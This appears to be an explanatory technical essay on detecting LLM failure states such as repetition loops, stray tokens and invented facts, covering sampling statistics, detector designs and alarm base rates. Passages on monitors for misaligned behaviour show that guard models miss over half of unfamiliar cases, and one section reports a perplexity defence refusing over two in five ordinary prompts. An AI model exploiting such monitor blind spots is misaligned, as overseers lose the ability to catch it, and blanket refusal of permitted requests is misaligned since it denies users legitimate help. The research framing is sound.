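Testing many different prompts is more informative than collecting many replies to the same prompt. For example, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* used only six prompts. In Gemma 4 E4B, editing three neurons lowered the loop rate by 16.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of 8.3 to 25.0 points if each reply is treated as independent. Accounting for the similarity between replies to the same prompt widened the interval to −2.1 to 49.0 points, so the edit might have no effect on other prompts.

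Testing several generation caps takes little extra work. Researchers can generate each reply once, with a cap of perhaps 32,000 tokens, then label the full reply and also its first 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. If most replies labeled "endless" at 2,000 tokens have ended properly by 32,000, the short cap created the failure state.

Each reply needs one label for its kind and another for its correctness, because a model can solve a problem and then loop. The labellers should not know which noise the model received, and their options must include "none of these". People can disagree even about loops; in the Gemma study, two human judgments on whether a reply was repetitive agreed for 69 of 81 replies, and a third settled the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the final human labels on 75 of them, so a language model could probably label most of the 45,000 replies after people had checked a sample.

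The final step is to train a classifier on labelled failures from one kind of noise and apply it to failures from another. These invented results show what would count as evidence for each view:

| Measurement | If failures form a few states | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Failures labelled "none of these" | 5% | 45% |
| Replies with a middling repetition score over their last 200 tokens | 3% | 30% |
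| Classifier trained on typos: accuracy on new typo failures | 92% | 90% |
| The same classifier: accuracy on failures from random tokens | 88% | 55% |

Judging a classifier requires both accuracy figures, because one that does well on typos and badly on random tokens has learned to recognize only typo failures, and its labels don't reliably apply to failures on random tokens.

Researchers could test whether a failure persists after the noise is removed by keeping the first half of a failed reply, replacing the damaged request with the clean one, and letting the model continue. If the model still loops, the loop no longer depends on the noise. They should report the results separately for each failure state, since loops might pass every test while incoherent drift passes none.

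### Why rare failures need special sampling

Even 45,000 replies can miss a rare failure, particularly when they are divided among 30 combinations of noise. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a service that received a million such prompts a day could still have about 3,000 failures daily. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such trials.

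Estimating a rate takes more trials than ruling one out. With N random prompts, the standard error as a share of the rate itself is

√((1 − p) / (N × p)).

Estimating a failure rate of 10% from 200 prompts gives a relative error of about 21%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same precision takes about 22,000 prompts. RareTrap, which works up from milder failures to rare ones, never used more than 3,700 replies for one estimate, but its accuracy for very rare failures is unproven.

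This stepwise search needs a failure that comes in degrees. A reply can be nearly long enough or nearly repetitive enough to count as a failure, which helps direct the search. It's much harder to say when a model has nearly invented a fact. If a failure state had no milder versions, the search would be no better than random sampling.

The choice of prompts also limits what developers can infer from a test about everyday use. Eshra and colleagues contrast their nonsense prompts with OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs in realistic conversations but is less precise when the behaviour is rare. A developer could use realistic conversations to measure common failures and a stepwise search to find rare ones, but shouldn't combine the two sets of rates.

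### What a monitor can watch

Once a model is in use, a monitor has to assess each reply without a correct answer to compare it with. The five signals below differ in the resources they require and in which output states they can reveal.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences | Exact loops and lists that collapse onto one entry | Invention, drift, single refusals and doubts that the model keeps rephrasing |
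| Length | Runaway and empty replies | Any failure of ordinary length |
| Token probabilities | Exact loops and stray tokens | Confident invention and misreadings |
| Internal activations | Loops, sometimes before they start, and some unfamiliar input | Failures unlike those used to set up the monitor |
| The input | Many kinds of gibberish | Loops and inventions after ordinary questions |

Stock refusals are easiest to find by comparing replies. A single "I can't help with that" contains no repetition, but the sentence stands out when it appears in thousands of replies to unrelated requests. Comparing outputs would also have exposed the finance model that put "USD 3.3 billion" in more than a third of its summaries, although each summary looked plausible by itself.

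### Repetition and length

The detector in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* flags a reply if it ends with a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or if it has four consecutive lines that are identical apart from numbering, capitals and spacing. Of the 81 replies labelled by humans, it caught 82% of the repetitive ones, and 88% of those it flagged were repetitive. For a detector from the company Liquid AI, 96% of the flagged replies were repetitive, but it caught only 59% of the repetitive replies. Most of the loops it missed were numbered lists whose entries had become identical.

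The first detector missed eight repetitive replies, in which the repeated block was longer than 40 tokens or the wording kept changing. Most of its false alarms came from lines that were blank after the program removed their formatting. The 81 replies included many deliberately chosen loops, so these figures are a poor guide to how often alarms would be correct in ordinary use.

Compression is another cheap way to find repetition. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe how the company Zyphra monitored a small reasoning model during reinforcement learning. Their program splits each reply into chunks and compresses each chunk using the text just before it:

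r = compressed size / original size.

If any chunk compresses to less than a twentieth of its size (r < 0.05), the whole reply earns no reward, even if its final answer is right. The program searches only the previous 1,024 bytes for repeats, which is 256 tokens if each takes four bytes, so it could miss a loop with a longer cycle. It may also miss rephrased doubts, because they compress less than exact copies.

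A length alarm catches some replies that repetition detectors miss. In the Gemma researchers' test of Qwen3.5-4B, only 95 of 400 replies ended by themselves, and the other 305 reached the token limit. The Liquid AI detector flagged 181 replies as repetitive, so it did not flag at least 124 of those that reached the limit.

But length alone is a poor sign of a loop if the limit is low. With a limit of 1,536 tokens and reasoning on, Gemma 4 26B failed to finish 40 of 48 replies, and at most five of those were loops. Some prompts asked for long lists, such as all 118 chemical elements, so many of the unfinished replies may have needed more tokens. A length alarm should therefore have a separate threshold for each model and type of task.

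### Token probabilities and stray tokens

An exact loop clearly changes a model's next-token probabilities. Duan and colleagues found that when a loop began in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score of the top token jumped and the entropy fell towards zero. Entropy is also close to zero when a model copies a quotation, writes routine code or gives a stock refusal, so low entropy is better evidence of a loop when it lasts for hundreds of tokens and the text is repeating too.

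Stray tokens show the opposite pattern, since the model assigned them extremely low probability. Washbourne and colleagues found short bursts of them in the ZAYA1 model's reasoning, such as a Tibetan character or an unused vocabulary entry in the middle of a sentence about brackets. The text afterwards mostly continued as if they weren't there. These bursts therefore don't persist as loops do, and they aren't among the five candidate output states.

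Their detector flags a token if it meets two conditions. It must have a high number in the vocabulary, which is a rough sign of rarity, and its probability p must satisfy

log p < −log V − 2,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. If the model considered every token equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/V. The threshold is about 7.4 times lower. For ZAYA1's vocabulary of 262,272 entries, this is a probability of roughly one in 1.9 million.

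A decoder sometimes picks such a token because there are very many of them. If 100,000 rare tokens each have a probability of one in a billion, their combined probability is one in 10,000 at each step, so a reply of 10,000 tokens will contain one on average. The model's predictions at these points were often still reasonable. Its top three choices typically held about 70% of the probability, and the first choice was a sensible continuation, most often "the".

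This suggests a simple remedy, min-p sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction set to one in 100,000, the share of flagged replies fell from 19.9% to 0.1% in the team's worst version of the model.

That drop was almost inevitable, because a token that survives this rule can fall below the detector's threshold only if the model's top choice has a probability under about 5%. The result confirms that the rule removes the tokens the detector flags, but it can't show whether less extreme stray tokens remain.

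Washbourne and colleagues consider the detector useful for tracking a trend, but not precise or sensitive enough to decide which replies earn a reward. They don't report its error rates. During training, a reply that contains stray tokens is still rewarded if it reaches the right answer, which makes such tokens more likely in future.

### Internal activations

A monitor with access to the network's internal values can sometimes raise an alarm before anything is wrong with the text. The alarm that Duan and colleagues built for loops of repeated sentences does this with a running total:

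S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r),

where x_i measures how closely the internal state at sentence i resembles that of a loop, and r is the average score in normal replies. If four sentences score 2 above average, 1 below, 2 above and 2 above, the total goes from 2 to 1, then to 3 and 5. One odd sentence soon stops mattering, while a steady run of them builds up.

The alarm goes off only if the total stays above a limit for several sentences. Without this rule, it would have caught 6 to 14 percentage points more loops but interrupted 40 to 62% of normal replies. Even with the rule, it interrupts nearly 30% of them, which is too many for a system that stops replies automatically.

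Other monitors look for unfamiliar input instead of a particular failure. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Here h is the internal state for the new input, μ is the average state for normal inputs, and Σ describes how normal states vary. Because the distance is divided by the normal variation, a reading of 16 for a value that averages 10 is three units away if the value typically varies by 2, but only one unit away if it typically varies by 6.

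*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this distance together with a guard model, a separate model that screens for misbehaviour. The table shows the share of unfamiliar kinds of misaligned behaviour that each combination caught at a fixed rate of false alarms on acceptable cases. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is.

| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
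|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

The added signals helped at every level, but at a 1% false alarm rate even the best combination missed more than half of the cases. Using both signals was not always better than using one. The cases involved misaligned behaviour rather than garbled text, so the results show how hard it is to catch unfamiliar problems in general.

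Standard methods that rely on a model's output scores do even worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs passed. Across 14 image classifiers, an average of 66.5% of unusual inputs also passed. Most unusual inputs also passed with a language model trained to compare sentences.

*AP-OOD* (2026) improves out-of-distribution detection for models that summarise or translate by using information from individual tokens. In one of its examples, a news summariser receives a recipe, and the system could tell the user that it can't produce a summary.

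A more basic problem with all these methods is that unusual input and failed output don't always occur together. Qwen3-30B solved about 41% of arithmetic problems in which every longer word had its letters shuffled, so a monitor that blocked all such input would prevent many correct answers. It would also miss cases where reasoning models get stuck in loops on clean mathematics problems.

### Filters on improbable input

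A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability, without using the model's internal values. Perplexity is exp(NLL), so, like NLL, it can fall as the damage gets heavier. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it is about 1,340 with 30% random characters and about 810 with 50%. A filter with a limit of 1,000 would tend to block the lighter damage and let the heavier damage through.

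In July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 defences against prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested a perplexity filter with six open-weight chat models:

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe prompts from users, fully refused | 1.6–2.8% | 42.9–44.9% |
| Safe prompts with alarming words, fully refused | 0.4–8.0% | 11.6–20.4% |
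| Unsafe prompts accepted | 7.5–31.5% | 7.0–28.0% |

The filter refused more than two in five ordinary prompts. The refusal rate was nearly the same for all six models, which suggests that it depended mostly on the filter. The filter refused ordinary prompts more often than carefully written ones with alarming words, so it was probably reacting to untidy or unusual writing rather than to danger.

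The filter barely reduced the acceptance of unsafe prompts, because these were readable sentences. The comparison didn't include gibberish, so it doesn't show how well the filter would catch it. The filter left scores on arithmetic and exam questions almost unchanged, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues recommend such filters as a default for general-purpose assistants. The refusal rates make this advice hard to accept, at least at the threshold they used. Exam questions are cleanly written, so a filter can leave exam scores unchanged and still be unusable with real messages.

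Instead of refusing improbable input, a system would do less harm by asking the model to restore the text first or asking the user to confirm what they meant. Asking the model to restore the text first greatly helped Llama 3.1 70B with invisible characters.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor's error rates say little until they are combined with how common the failure is. Take an invented case in which one reply in 1,000 loops, and a detector catches 99% of loops but also flags 1% of normal replies. Among 100,000 replies there are 100 loops, of which it catches 99. There are also 99,900 normal replies, of which it flags 999. The share of alarms that are right is

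99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The same detector looks very different when loops are rarer or more common:

| Share of replies that loop | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

Real loop rates span this whole range. In tests by Duan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of problems designed to provoke loops and on 7.5% of graduate-level exam questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't loop on any of those exam questions. A developer who tests a detector on provoked loops will therefore see far more correct alarms than in ordinary use.

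Their early-warning alarm shows how large the difference can be. For Phi-4-reasoning, it caught 74% of loops and flagged 28% of normal replies in a test set where about half of the replies looped. If only one reply in 1,000 looped, fewer than three in 1,000 alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on everyday requests than on those puzzles, but it would have to be far lower for the alarm to be usable.

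Detection of exact loops is easy to improve by waiting for more repetitions before raising an alarm, because a loop continues while a table with three identical rows soon ends. If waiting lowered the false-alarm rate in the invented example from 1% to 0.01% and the detection rate from 99% to 95%, there would be 95 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so roughly 90% of alarms would be correct. Waiting uses a few hundred extra tokens per loop, which is little compared with running to a cap of 20,000.

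The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what the system does after an alarm. Ten false alarms for each real loop may be tolerable if the system just generates a new reply, but not if it blocks the user's request.

### The case for and against watching for known states

Regular states make monitoring practical. A program can detect an exact loop without interpreting the text, checking it against a right answer or running a second model. When it finds one, the operator knows to stop the reply and try again. For example, Zyphra trusted its repetition detector to cancel rewards automatically, but not its detector for stray tokens, which are a less regular kind of failure.

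The strongest objection to anomaly monitoring is that the most harmful failures may be the least visible. Fluent invented text has normal length, little repetition and often high probability. Detecting it requires checking facts, which works well only for obvious cases. Li and Liu compared their automatic detector of invented financial claims with human labels on 50 examples. It missed 1.1% of overt inventions, but 46.6% of unsupported claims about absolute amounts and 45.7% of claims that were only implied. The true miss rates may be higher, because these figures exclude cases on which the two human annotators disagreed, and they disagreed much more often on the subtler claims.

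Suppressing a visible failure state can also make the output worse in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Measures that reduce repetition can increase invention, as raising the temperature did in experiments. The edit to two neurons in Gemma 4 E2B also had a side effect with reasoning on: the number of replies that ended by themselves fell from 44 to 33 out of 48. Loops rose only from zero to one, so an operator who tracked only loops would have seen almost no change.

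Training a model against loops carries a similar risk. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, an early checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B from this training had no detected loops in 400 replies. By the end of the training data, 23 to 26 loops had returned, depending on the detector, and scores had fallen sharply on six of seven tests of general ability. Developers who stop at the first loop-free result also need to test general ability.

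A monitor built for known states can also miss new ones. One designed to detect loops, stock replies, invention, drift and empty replies would have missed stray tokens and sudden changes of language. One safeguard is to have people regularly read a random sample of the unflagged replies. If they read 1,000, check the facts as well, and find nothing wrong, probably fewer than 0.3% of unflagged replies are bad.
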